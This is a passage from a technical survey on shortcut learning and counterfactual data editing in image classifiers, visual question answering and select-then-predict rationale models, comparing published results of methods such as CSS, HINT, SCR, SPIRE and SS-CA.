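| Generated filling and shuffled backgrounds | 81.2 | 71.5 | 54.2 |
| Both, with saliency penalty | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.5 |

Removing objects improved accuracy by only 2.5 points when the background pointed to the wrong class, and shuffling the background pixels improved it by more than twice as much. Shuffling also improved accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is useful, so part of its benefit must come from better recognition of the objects. Chang and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the background more directly, by swapping in a background from the next class and recording how much the probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 points after ordinary training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with objects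 removed and 6.8 with everything combined. By this measure, removing objects reduced reliance on the background more than shuffling did.

Training on enough unedited photographs can also make a classifier rely less on the background. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on ImageNet-9 scored 48.8% on images with backgrounds from the next class, and one trained on about four times as many unedited photographs scored 71.2%. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds gave almost the same result (71.1%) without extra photographs, but accuracy on the originals fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Chang and colleagues also found that the advantage of their edits shrank when they added unedited photographs without boxes. As with sentence pairs, the value of editing depends on how hard it is to get new examples.

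### Birds and camera traps

Waterbirds is a dataset of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The flipped test set contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

| Training | Usual backgrounds | Flipped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Weak saliency penalty | 98.4 | 77.6 |
| Birds removed, shuffled pixels | 98.1 | 71.7 |
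| Birds removed, generated filling | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Backgrounds replaced with noise | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Generated filling, noise and saliency penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 |

Here, removing the object was the most effective single method, as long as the filled-in area looked natural. Removing it did more harm than good when the gap was filled with shuffled pixels or random noise.

The third collection is the only one with a natural change of background. Caltech Camera Traps contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the American Southwest, and the harder test uses photographs from locations absent from the training data. Chang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Ordinary training scored 70.2 at new locations. Removing the animals gave scores between 68.9 and 70.8, depending on how the gap was filled. This is no clear change, since results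 varied by one to three points between runs. The saliency penalty alone scored 72.2, and combining it with tile-filled removals scored 74.0.

Tiles were the worst filling on ImageNet-9 but part of the best combination here. Chang and colleagues recommend trying every filling. To choose one, a developer therefore needs some test data on which the shortcut fails.

### Saliency penalties, and maps that look right

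A saliency penalty acts on the explanation instead of the data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the parts of each input that shouldn't matter, and penalised the classifier for being sensitive to them:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk )²

Here A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability of class k. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would change the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full loss also has a standard term that keeps the parameters small.)

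Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated which digit it was, but in testing the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images. A network trained with the penalty on the squares scored about 96%, about as well as one trained on digits without squares. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. If λ is much higher, the network stops learning the task and does no better than guessing.

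Chang and colleagues penalised the gradient of the correct class's score, because the original form had worked poorly for them. They then checked how well each classifier's saliency map matched the outline of the object. A score of 100 would mean that every pixel of the object ranks above every pixel of the background. These are the results on ImageNet-9 with backgrounds from the next class:

| Training | Match between map and object | Accuracy |
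|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 47.5 |
| Objects removed, generated filling | 58.7 | 50.0 |
| Strong saliency penalty | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| Backgrounds shuffled | 61.6 | 53.3 |
| All three methods, weak penalty | 61.2 | 55.5 |

The strong penalty moved the map onto the object as well as the most accurate method did, but the resulting classifier was less accurate than one with ordinary training. The discrepancy was larger on Waterbirds, where a strong penalty raised the match between map and object on flipped backgrounds from 48.8 to 57.7 but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.4%. Removing birds raised accuracy to 85.6% and left the match almost unchanged at 48.4. Across all the trained classifiers, the match accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy on backgrounds from the next class, but only 8% on Waterbirds with flipped backgrounds.

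One likely reason is that a gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose a network contains a water detector that outputs 1 for anything close to water and 0 for anything close to land. Making one pixel of a lake slightly brighter has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, but replacing the lake with a forest still changes the prediction. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, suggest a similar explanation for why such penalties are weak. In one of their examples, a photograph of a tennis player, the saliency map suggests that the classifier isn't using the person to detect the racket. When they erased the person, the classifier no longer detected the racket.

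Chang and colleagues describe maps that focus on the object as better explanations. They compared the maps with where a person says the object is, so they measured plausibility, as defined earlier, rather than faithfulness. The Waterbirds results give reason to doubt that the maps are faithful.

### What the filling gives away

If a program cuts out a bird along its outline and paints the gap black, the picture still contains the shape of a bird. Labelling it "not a bird" teaches the classifier to ignore a bird's shape, which is good evidence. Xiao and colleagues measured how much such traces reveal by training and testing networks on pictures without their objects, where guessing would be right 11% of the time.

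| What replaces the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black, in the shape of the object | 70.9 |
| Black box | 54.3 |
| Box filled with tiles of background | 50.3 |

Most of the 50.3% comes from the background, but the outline adds about 17 points compared with a black box. For this reason, Chang and colleagues removed whole boxes on ImageNet-9. Boxes also reveal something about the object, because their size depends on it. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on pictures with the objects boxed out.

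*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that the shape of the deleted region was almost as informative as the image. The researchers deleted the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, then trained a network only on masks showing which pixels were deleted. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, compared with 85% for full images. These masks came from a trained classifier's own saliency scores, so they may contain more information about the label than a box drawn by a person.

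The filling can also signal that something is missing. Rong and colleagues trained a second network to predict which pixels were original, and it made almost no mistakes when the filling was one fixed colour. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes image classifiers that respond more to the pattern of masked patches than to the visible content. A classifier trained on pictures with the object removed can therefore learn that a grey box means "not this class" and keep using the background in every picture without a box.

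That may explain why tiles did so badly on ImageNet-9. Xiao and colleagues had used tiles to erase the original objects from the backgrounds in their mixed test sets. A classifier that had learned to treat tiles as a sign of a missing object would make mistakes on those test sets, even when the background came from the right class, but would perform normally on unedited photographs. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.8% on same-class backgrounds but hardly changed on the originals. It also fits the results on Waterbirds, where tiles helped and the test images don't contain them.

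More natural fillings are harder to detect but have other problems. Shuffled pixels keep the object's colours. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. This made the edits much harder to find, but it fills a large gap with only a smooth blur. Generative networks produce the most realistic fillings, but Xiao and colleagues avoided them because such a network may have learned the same correlations as the classifier and might, for example, add an insect when completing a picture of a flower.

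### A shortcut learned in reverse

Even if a program perfectly fills the gap where the object was, the labels are still a problem. Suppose a training set has 100 waterbirds, 90 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 10 of them on water. The program removes every bird and reverses every label.

| Pictures with water | Labelled "waterbird" | Labelled "landbird" | Share "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
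| With birds | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Without birds | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Over the whole set, water no longer predicts the label. But a classifier can learn the reverse shortcut from the birdless pictures, as it can from reviews stripped of their opinions, because the label is "landbird" in 90% of the birdless pictures with water. Training favors this shortcut because it can lower the average cross-entropy in these pictures to 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that ignores the background and has to give each label a probability of 0.5.

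The effect on pictures with birds depends on the classifier. Suppose it adds a score for the bird to a score for the background. Once the bird's score is large enough to determine the classification of every picture with a bird, only the birdless pictures affect the background's score. The best score for water is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so water counts against "waterbird" in every picture, including those with birds. A more flexible network can count water against "waterbird" only in birdless pictures and keep the original shortcut for the rest.

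Replacing each bird with one of the other kind would avoid the problem, because every picture would then contain evidence for its label. Chang and colleagues found that using equal probability as the target worked poorly, although it should also avoid the problem, as with the reviews. They give no figures for this target, so the reason is unclear.

Their other results test this indirectly. If the classifier mainly followed the reversed rule in pictures with birds, its accuracy would be higher on flipped backgrounds than on usual ones. After training with birds removed, accuracy on flipped backgrounds was still 9.6 points lower, compared with 22.3 points lower after ordinary training. On ImageNet-9, a background from the next class still raised the probability of that class. So the original shortcut became weaker but didn't reverse. The drop from 98.4% to 95.2% on usual backgrounds could come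 from a partly reversed rule or just from losing a helpful shortcut. Telling which would require testing the classifier on backgrounds without birds, and Chang and colleagues don't report doing that.

Plumb and colleagues studied a related imbalance in detecting whether an object is present. Their classifier found 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in those without people. Their example uses 200 photographs in the same proportions as the bird example above. The column for removing every racket is calculated from their description of that method.

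| Photographs | Original | Remove racket or person at random | Remove every racket | Balanced edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 100 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Share with racket, if there is a person | 90% | 62% | 47% | 50% |
| Share with racket, if there is no person | 10% | 33% | 9% | 50% |

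Removing every racket doesn't balance the data here, because it never adds a racket to a photograph without one. It also makes every grey box a sign of "no racket". A method called SPIRE balances the edits. It removes rackets from 40 of the photographs that show both a person and a racket, and people from another 40, then adds rackets or people to photographs that show neither. Half the grey boxes now hide rackets and half hide people, so a box no longer predicts the label. Someone has to identify the shortcut before SPIRE can be used.

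Plumb and colleagues compared the three methods on eight pairs of objects, testing only on unedited photographs. SPIRE had the highest accuracy when all four kinds of photograph counted equally. Removing only the main object was somewhat better at preventing false detections triggered by people in the photographs, but it usually lowered overall accuracy too much. In their tuning experiment, grey boxes and generated fillings gave almost the same accuracy with SPIRE (70.4% and 70.2%), which suggests that a visible filling does less harm when it is equally common with both labels.

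The gains were smaller on the full collection, where the researchers found 29 shortcuts and corrected them together. Average precision, a measure of detection quality, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced data and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. On a separate collection of objects in unusual settings, it rose from 38.9 to 41.3.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) also uses the two edits that Chang and colleagues combined, removing objects and altering backgrounds. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) instead generates new images in which shape, texture and background can each come from a different class.

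### Letting the model choose what to remove

All these methods need someone to mark the object. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use the classifier's own behaviour to choose the regions. Their method, SS-CA, addresses a different fault, in which a classifier recognises a swan only by its head and fails when the head is hidden, although the neck and wings are still visible. It works in four steps:

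1. Pick a rival class that the classifier also considers likely, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose.
2. Divide the picture into regions and select them one at a time. Each new region should be the one that does most to shift the prediction from "goose" to "coot" when it is deleted, while still supporting "goose" when shown without the rest.
3. Fill the selected regions with a blend of a blurred copy, a low-detail copy and the average colour. Keep the result only if the classifier is now less sure of "goose" but still predicts it.
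4. Train on the result with its original label.

The second step combines the ideas behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The last step keeps the original label, whereas Chang and colleagues change it. Keeping the label is safer when a model chooses the regions. If a classifier recognises cows by grass, SS-CA will blur the grass and correctly keep the label "cow".

Chen and colleagues tested several image models on ImageNet and on two collections of artworks and sketches of the same kinds of object. For CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, they trained only a final layer.

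| Model and training | ImageNet | Artworks | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 71.4 | 31.6 | 33.9 |
| CLIP, selected regions without the blended filling | 72.4 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| CLIP, full SS-CA | 77.1 | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 79.0 | 36.8 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-101, full SS-CA | 78.9 | 38.4 | 26.8 |

The 18-point gain on artworks is by far the largest, and about 15 points of it appeared only when the researchers added the blended filling. None of the versions they compare uses that filling on randomly chosen regions, so it isn't clear how much the search for regions contributes. ResNet-101, an older kind of network, gained one or two points on artworks and sketches and nothing on ImageNet. Training took about one and a half times as long as usual.

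These tests change the picture's style but not its background, so they don't show whether SS-CA weakens a background shortcut. SS-CA could even strengthen one. Suppose a classifier recognises swans partly by the bird and partly by the lake. If SS-CA blurs most of the bird, the classifier may still predict "swan" because of the lake. The edited picture then passes the check in the third step, and training on it reinforces the classifier's reliance on the lake.

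## Masking parts of images and questions in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the man's tie?", and chooses an answer from a list of a thousand or more. The evidence is usually in a small part of the photograph. But a model can often guess the answer from the question alone, a shortcut that the photograph classifiers didn't have.

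### The same openings with different answers

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answer "2" to questions beginning "How many" and "white" to questions beginning "What color is". This does little to lower their scores on an ordinary test.

VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors", re-divides an existing collection, VQA v2, into training and test sets. It groups questions by their opening words and correct answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". Each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. *AdaVQA* (2021) reports that, in a version built from an older collection, 1 and 3 make up about half of the training answers to "how many" questions, while 2 and 4 make up around three quarters of the test answers.

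Answering each question with the most common training answer for its opening words is 32.1% accurate on VQA v2 but only 8.8% on VQA-CP. Models that used the photographs also did much worse on VQA-CP, where the accuracy of the best one tested fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

### Masking the critical object or word

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, present a method called CSS that makes edited copies without human help. It starts from a standard model, UpDn, in which an object detector turns the photograph into a list of objects, each described by a vector vᵢ. CSS then finds and masks the critical objects:

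1. Keep only objects whose names resemble a noun in the question or answer.
2. Score each object by adding up the entries of the gradient ∂P(a)/∂vᵢ, where P(a) is the model's probability for the correct answer a.
3. Take the highest-scoring objects until their share of the total of exp(score) exceeds 0.65. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the first has 67% of the total, so it is the only critical one.
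4. Remove the critical objects and keep the question.

CSS edits questions in a similar way. It scores each word, keeps the opening words, and replaces the highest-scoring remaining word with a blank, so the edited question no longer mentions a tie.

To assign new answers, CSS runs the model on the critical objects alone. If "green" is among the model's top answers given only the tie, "green" no longer counts as correct for the copy without the tie. Often no correct answer is left, and the target is then zero for every candidate answer.

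As with AutoCAD, a model that relies on the wrong object may select that object for masking. The filter in the first step limits this risk but can let irrelevant objects through.

Chen and colleagues added CSS to UpDn and to LMH, which trains UpDn alongside a second model that receives only the question. LMH shifts UpDn's training toward examples that the question-only model gets wrong.

| Training | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
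|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.7 | 41.9 | 12.7 | 45.9 |
| UpDn with CSS | 41.2 | 44.0 | 12.8 | 47.5 |
| LMH | 52.5 | 69.8 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| LMH with CSS | 59.0 | 84.4 | 49.4 | 48.2 |

Adding CSS to LMH raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 6.5 points and set a record, but most of the gain came from yes/no questions. On VQA v2, where a question's opening words still help predict the answer, CSS lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.6% to 59.9%.

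Chen and colleagues also report that the objects with the most influence on the answer were more relevant to the question with CSS than with LMH (33.4 against 29.7). They had no human marks to compare with, so they measured relevance by the same similarity to nouns that CSS uses in its first step. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), changed the measure to give credit only for correct answers. On this measure, the original CSS scored below LMH (16.5 against 17.8), though an improved version scored 18.8.

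### Aligning the gradient with the edit

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the pairing of originals and edited copies, which ordinary training ignores. Let x be the vector for an example, x′ the vector for its counterfactual, and g the gradient of the model's output at x, which points in the direction that raises the output fastest. Gradient supervision adds the loss

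1 − (g · d) / (‖g‖ ‖d‖), where d = x′ − x

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and d. The loss is 0 when the gradient points from the example straight towards its counterfactual, and 1 when the gradient is at right angles to that direction.

Suppose each input has two features, the evidence x₁ and a shortcut x₂. A negative example at (−1, 1) has a positive counterfactual at (1, 1), so d = (2, 0). Two linear classifiers both fit this pair:

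| Classifier's score | At (−1, 1) | At (1, 1) | Gradient | Added loss | At (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | −3 | 3 | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 | −3 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0.29 | −3 |

Cross-entropy can't distinguish the two classifiers, because each training example gets the same score from both. But the second classifier also uses the shortcut, so it misclassifies a positive example at (1, −1), where the shortcut points the wrong way. The added loss favours the first classifier. The published formula omits the condition that d has to run from the copy to the original if the original is the positive example. The loss also discourages using any evidence that the edit left unchanged, so Joshi and He's objection to incomplete edits applies here too.

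For VQA-CP, the researchers used maps of the image regions people needed to see to answer a question, which were available for about 7% of the training questions. They removed those regions from copies of the images and set the target for every answer to zero. The stronger of two models reached 46.0% accuracy with the edited copies but no gradient supervision, and 46.8% with both. The gain came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.5%. Accuracy on "other" questions went from 46.0% to 45.9%.

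The other tasks gave clearer results. One was listing the objects in photographs from the COCO collection, where the edited copies had objects erased and labels changed to match. The others used Kaushik and colleagues' reviews and sentence pairs. The table gives average precision for COCO and accuracy for the rest.

| Test | Originals | With edited copies | With gradient supervision | Same, random pairs |
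|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original photographs | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| COCO, edited photographs | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

The last column is a control in which d connects two unrelated examples. With these random pairs, the benefit disappeared on photographs and reviews. On MNLI, they recovered 3.3 of the 4.4 points that true pairs did, so most of that gain didn't depend on what the editors had changed. Teney and colleagues report no such control for VQA-CP.

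### Relevant, irrelevant and random cues

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this kind of control on HINT and SCR, two methods that had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points. Both train a model to be more sensitive to the regions that people consider relevant, and both measure sensitivity by the same summed gradients as CSS. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from people's. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most important region influences a wrong answer more than the correct one.

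*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes two sources for the human cues. For one, people chose which parts of a blurred photograph to sharpen in order to answer a question. For the other, people wrote a justification of the answer.

Shrestha and colleagues trained each method on these cues and on three kinds of wrong ones. Irrelevant cues reversed the human scores, so the least relevant regions counted most. Fixed random cues gave each region an arbitrary score, while changing random cues had new scores on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

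| Cues | HINT, all | HINT, yes/no | HINT, other | SCR, all | SCR, yes/no | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Human | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Changing random | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 |

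Wrong cues worked as well as right ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of cue (p was at least 0.3 in every comparison), while every version differed clearly from UpDn. Models trained with human cues and models trained with wrong cues were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra penalty kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training set, so UpDn tends to answer "no". In the test set "yes" is more common, so anything that weakens this tendency raises the test score. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and both methods also reduced accuracy on VQA v2.

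To test this explanation, they dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

The control shows that at most 0.2 of HINT's 8.1-point gain on VQA-CP came from the cues being correct. Without the control, the gain would have looked like good evidence that HINT had taught the model to use the right regions, because the test is designed to defeat the shortcut. Higher accuracy on VQA-CP shows that a model relies less on the question's opening, but not what it relies on instead.

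The human cues had some effect. On "other" questions, SCR scored three points higher with human cues than with random ones, though less than a point higher than UpDn. Human cues also shifted the model's sensitivity towards the relevant regions more than wrong cues did. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Shrestha and colleagues didn't test CSS. The closest control is in the follow-up by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, which adds a contrastive loss to an improved CSS. That loss raised accuracy from 59.5% to 61.1% when the contrasting examples had critical objects or words masked. With random images and questions as the contrasting examples, accuracy rose to 60.7%. Most of the added gain therefore didn't require finding the evidence, but this comparison doesn't measure the gain from using masked copies in ordinary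 training.

### High scores without looking

Other problems come from the way VQA-CP is built. If most "no" questions with a given opening are in the training set, most of the test questions with that opening have the answer "yes". Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how well a model can score by exploiting this reversal alone. Their program looks only at the opening words and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. If an opening had 90 "no" answers and 10 "yes" answers in training, the program guesses "yes" nine times out of ten.

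The guessing program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, close to the 84.4% and 49.4% that LMH with CSS scored. A model can therefore reach scores like these without using the photograph, though this doesn't mean that LMH with CSS guesses. On "other" questions, which have many possible answers, the guessing program scored almost zero.

A second baseline is closer to CSS. Teney, Kafle and colleagues paired each training question with a random photograph and trained UpDn to lower its score for the original answer. This method doesn't require finding critical objects, because nearly the whole image is irrelevant to the question. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but on "other" questions it rose only from 44.0% to 44.2%. On held-out training questions, it fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. A weaker penalty gave 46.0% on "other" questions with a smaller drop on the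 held-out ones, which the researchers regard as a possible real improvement.

They criticise three common practices:

- **Using knowledge of how the test was built.** Many methods specifically target the link between openings and answers, so they may not help with other shortcuts. CSS uses the dataset's list of openings to decide which words to leave unmasked.
- **Tuning on the test set.** VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers often choose their settings by test accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared settings for CSS this way. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel held out 8,000 training questions instead.
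- **Retraining before checking ordinary accuracy.** Researchers usually train a second copy on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced, and test that. For the random-photograph baseline, this makes a loss of ten points look like a loss of less than three.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out and VQA-CP questions, and focusing on "other" questions. CSS gained 1.6 points on "other" questions with UpDn and 2.7 with LMH. These gains are harder to explain by guessing, but without a random-mask control we can't conclude from them that the model uses the right objects.

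### Replies and harder tests

Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that "other" questions are the more reliable test. They also used GQA-OOD, which tests a model on answers that are rare for their type of question. The original CSS lowered LMH's overall accuracy on GQA-OOD from 44.0% to 43.1% but raised its accuracy on the rare answers from 40.7% to 41.5%. Different versions of the contrastive loss brought overall accuracy to 45.4% and 47.9%, but UpDn reached 47.0% without LMH or CSS.

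*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) responds directly to the random-cue result. It trains a model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, give all answers equal probability when those regions are missing, ignore changes elsewhere, and match people's ranking of the regions. This improved accuracy on several datasets, by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods on an out-of-distribution test with computer-generated scenes. The improvement disappeared when random marks replaced the human ones. Human marks can therefore help, at least when training uses them in several ways at once.

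Ying and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible and unfaithful. More surprisingly, their measures of whether a model used the right regions were no better than ordinary accuracy at predicting out-of-distribution accuracy.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the earlier tests were unfair. These models receive only an object detector's output, and the detector often misses or misdescribes the relevant object. If it hasn't recognised the tie, directing the model to that region can't help. When they corrected this problem, methods of this kind were much more effective.

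A model can also use the photograph and still take a shortcut. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for rules that predict an answer from question words and objects. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph shows a racket, "tennis" is correct for 98% of 667 training examples. The rule fails when the question is about the soccer field in the background. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found combine words with objects. On questions where such rules fail, existing methods for reducing shortcuts were largely ineffective. CSS could reinforce the tennis shortcut, since "racket" resembles "tennis" and the method may mask the racket as critical evidence.

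### Removing objects for newer models

Current vision-language models that write free text about images make similar mistakes. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes models of various sizes that still report an object after it has been edited out of an image, because such scenes usually contain it. The method uses these images in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. *CFCamo* (2026) erases the target from training images so that a system for finding camouflaged objects also learns when to report nothing. *CounterVid* (2026) changes the action in a video but keeps the scene, and trains the model to prefer the video that matches the answer.

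For methods that remove objects, the equivalent of Shrestha and colleagues' control is to train on images with an irrelevant object removed and compare the gains with those from removing the relevant object. The test set also needs images with an irrelevant object removed, paired with their original answers. A model that has only become more reluctant to mention objects will do better when the object asked about is gone, but it will start denying objects that are still there.

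## Classifiers that select their evidence before they decide

The classifiers described so far receive the whole input, so researchers have to test afterwards which parts mattered. A select-then-predict model instead uses two networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, which serve as the rationale. The predictor then classifies the text from those words alone.

### How the two networks learn

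Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design and trained it without any human-marked evidence. For each word t, the selector sets zₜ to 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). Both networks learn to minimise the expected value of

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is low when the selected words are enough to predict the rating. The second penalises each selected word, and the third penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases. A five-word phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, while five scattered words have ten. Because zₜ can't change gradually, the model is trained by sampling selections at random and making those for which the three terms have a low sum more likely.

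The test data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Of the words the classifier selected for the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention weights. For palate, the classifier's figure was 80.2%.

### What the selector can hide

The training objective does not distinguish evidence from shortcuts. Reviewers who like a beer's taste usually like its smell too, so words about taste help predict the smell rating, and the selector may pick them. A developer can then at least see from the rationale that the predictor uses the wrong words.

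A worse failure is possible because the selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and signal it to the predictor through what it highlights. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. The predictor is then always right, and the rationale is as short as possible.

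In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) produced such a code with L2X, a method of this kind, on pictures of handwritten digits. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel. One pixel normally can't reveal which digit is shown, but its position can encode the answer if each of the ten digits is assigned a different position.

The selector can also use an input without selecting it. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the best evidence if a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray is more useful if the test is normal. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the scan and the X-ray but leave that result out of the rationale. The guarantee that unselected inputs had no influence therefore covers only the predictor,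 not the model as a whole.

To remedy this, Yu and colleagues add a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and penalise the selector when this network succeeds. If the selector passes on only a full stop, all the words of praise remain unselected and the third network can easily predict the label. But the selector is also penalised for leaving out a shortcut. If words about taste predict the smell rating, the method pushes the selector to include them.

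### Replacing the selected words

Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, address shortcuts by changing the training data. Their procedure needs no human editors:

1. Train a select-then-predict model on the original reviews.
2. Train two language models, one per label, to fill the gaps left by the selected words. Each learns to write text that the first model gives the intended label and that another network can't distinguish from real reviews.
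3. In each training review, replace the selected words with text for the opposite label, keep everything else, and reverse the label.
4. Train a new selector and predictor on the originals and copies together, then fine-tune the predictor on the originals.

For example, the review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific." has a positive label for smell. The copy, "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific.", has a negative label. "Tastes terrific" now occurs once with each label, just as mentions of romance did in the movie reviews.

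Plyler and colleagues describe the effect in terms of mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose half the smell labels are positive, and the opinion on taste matches the label in 90% of reviews. The words about taste then provide 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. After perfect edits they provide 0 bits, while the words about smell are as informative as before. The drop matters because training a selector amounts to searching for the short selection with the most mutual information with the label. The search is approximate, so it can end with a strong shortcut even when better evidence is available.

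### When the first selection is wrong

The first selector has the fault that the procedure is meant to correct. If it picks the words about taste, the copy reads "This beer smells great. It tastes awful." and has a negative label for smell. "Smells great" now occurs with both labels, while the words about taste still predict the smell label as well as before.

Let α be the share of reviews with a wrong selection. Suppose that the evidence and the shortcut each predict the label correctly 75% of the time at first. In the combined data, the figures become

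evidence: (1 − α) × 75% + α × 50%

shortcut: α × 75% + (1 − α) × 50%

| Wrong selections | Evidence predicts the label | Shortcut predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| No copies added | 75% | 75% |
| 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 55% | 70% |

When the shortcut and the evidence start out equally informative, the copies help only if fewer than half the selections are wrong. Plyler and colleagues count the copies as helpful whenever the shortcut loses more information than the evidence does, so they conclude that a stronger shortcut leaves more room for error. If the shortcut starts at 90% and the evidence at 75%, the copies help by this criterion until a little over 80% of the selections are wrong.

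Even though the shortcut loses more information than the evidence does, it can still be the better predictor. In the same example, the evidence becomes the better predictor only if the selector's error rate is below about 38%. A selector trained on data with such a strong shortcut is likely to make more errors than that. Plyler and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with each improved selector, but this would work only if the first round improves the selector enough.

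### Results on beer and hotel reviews

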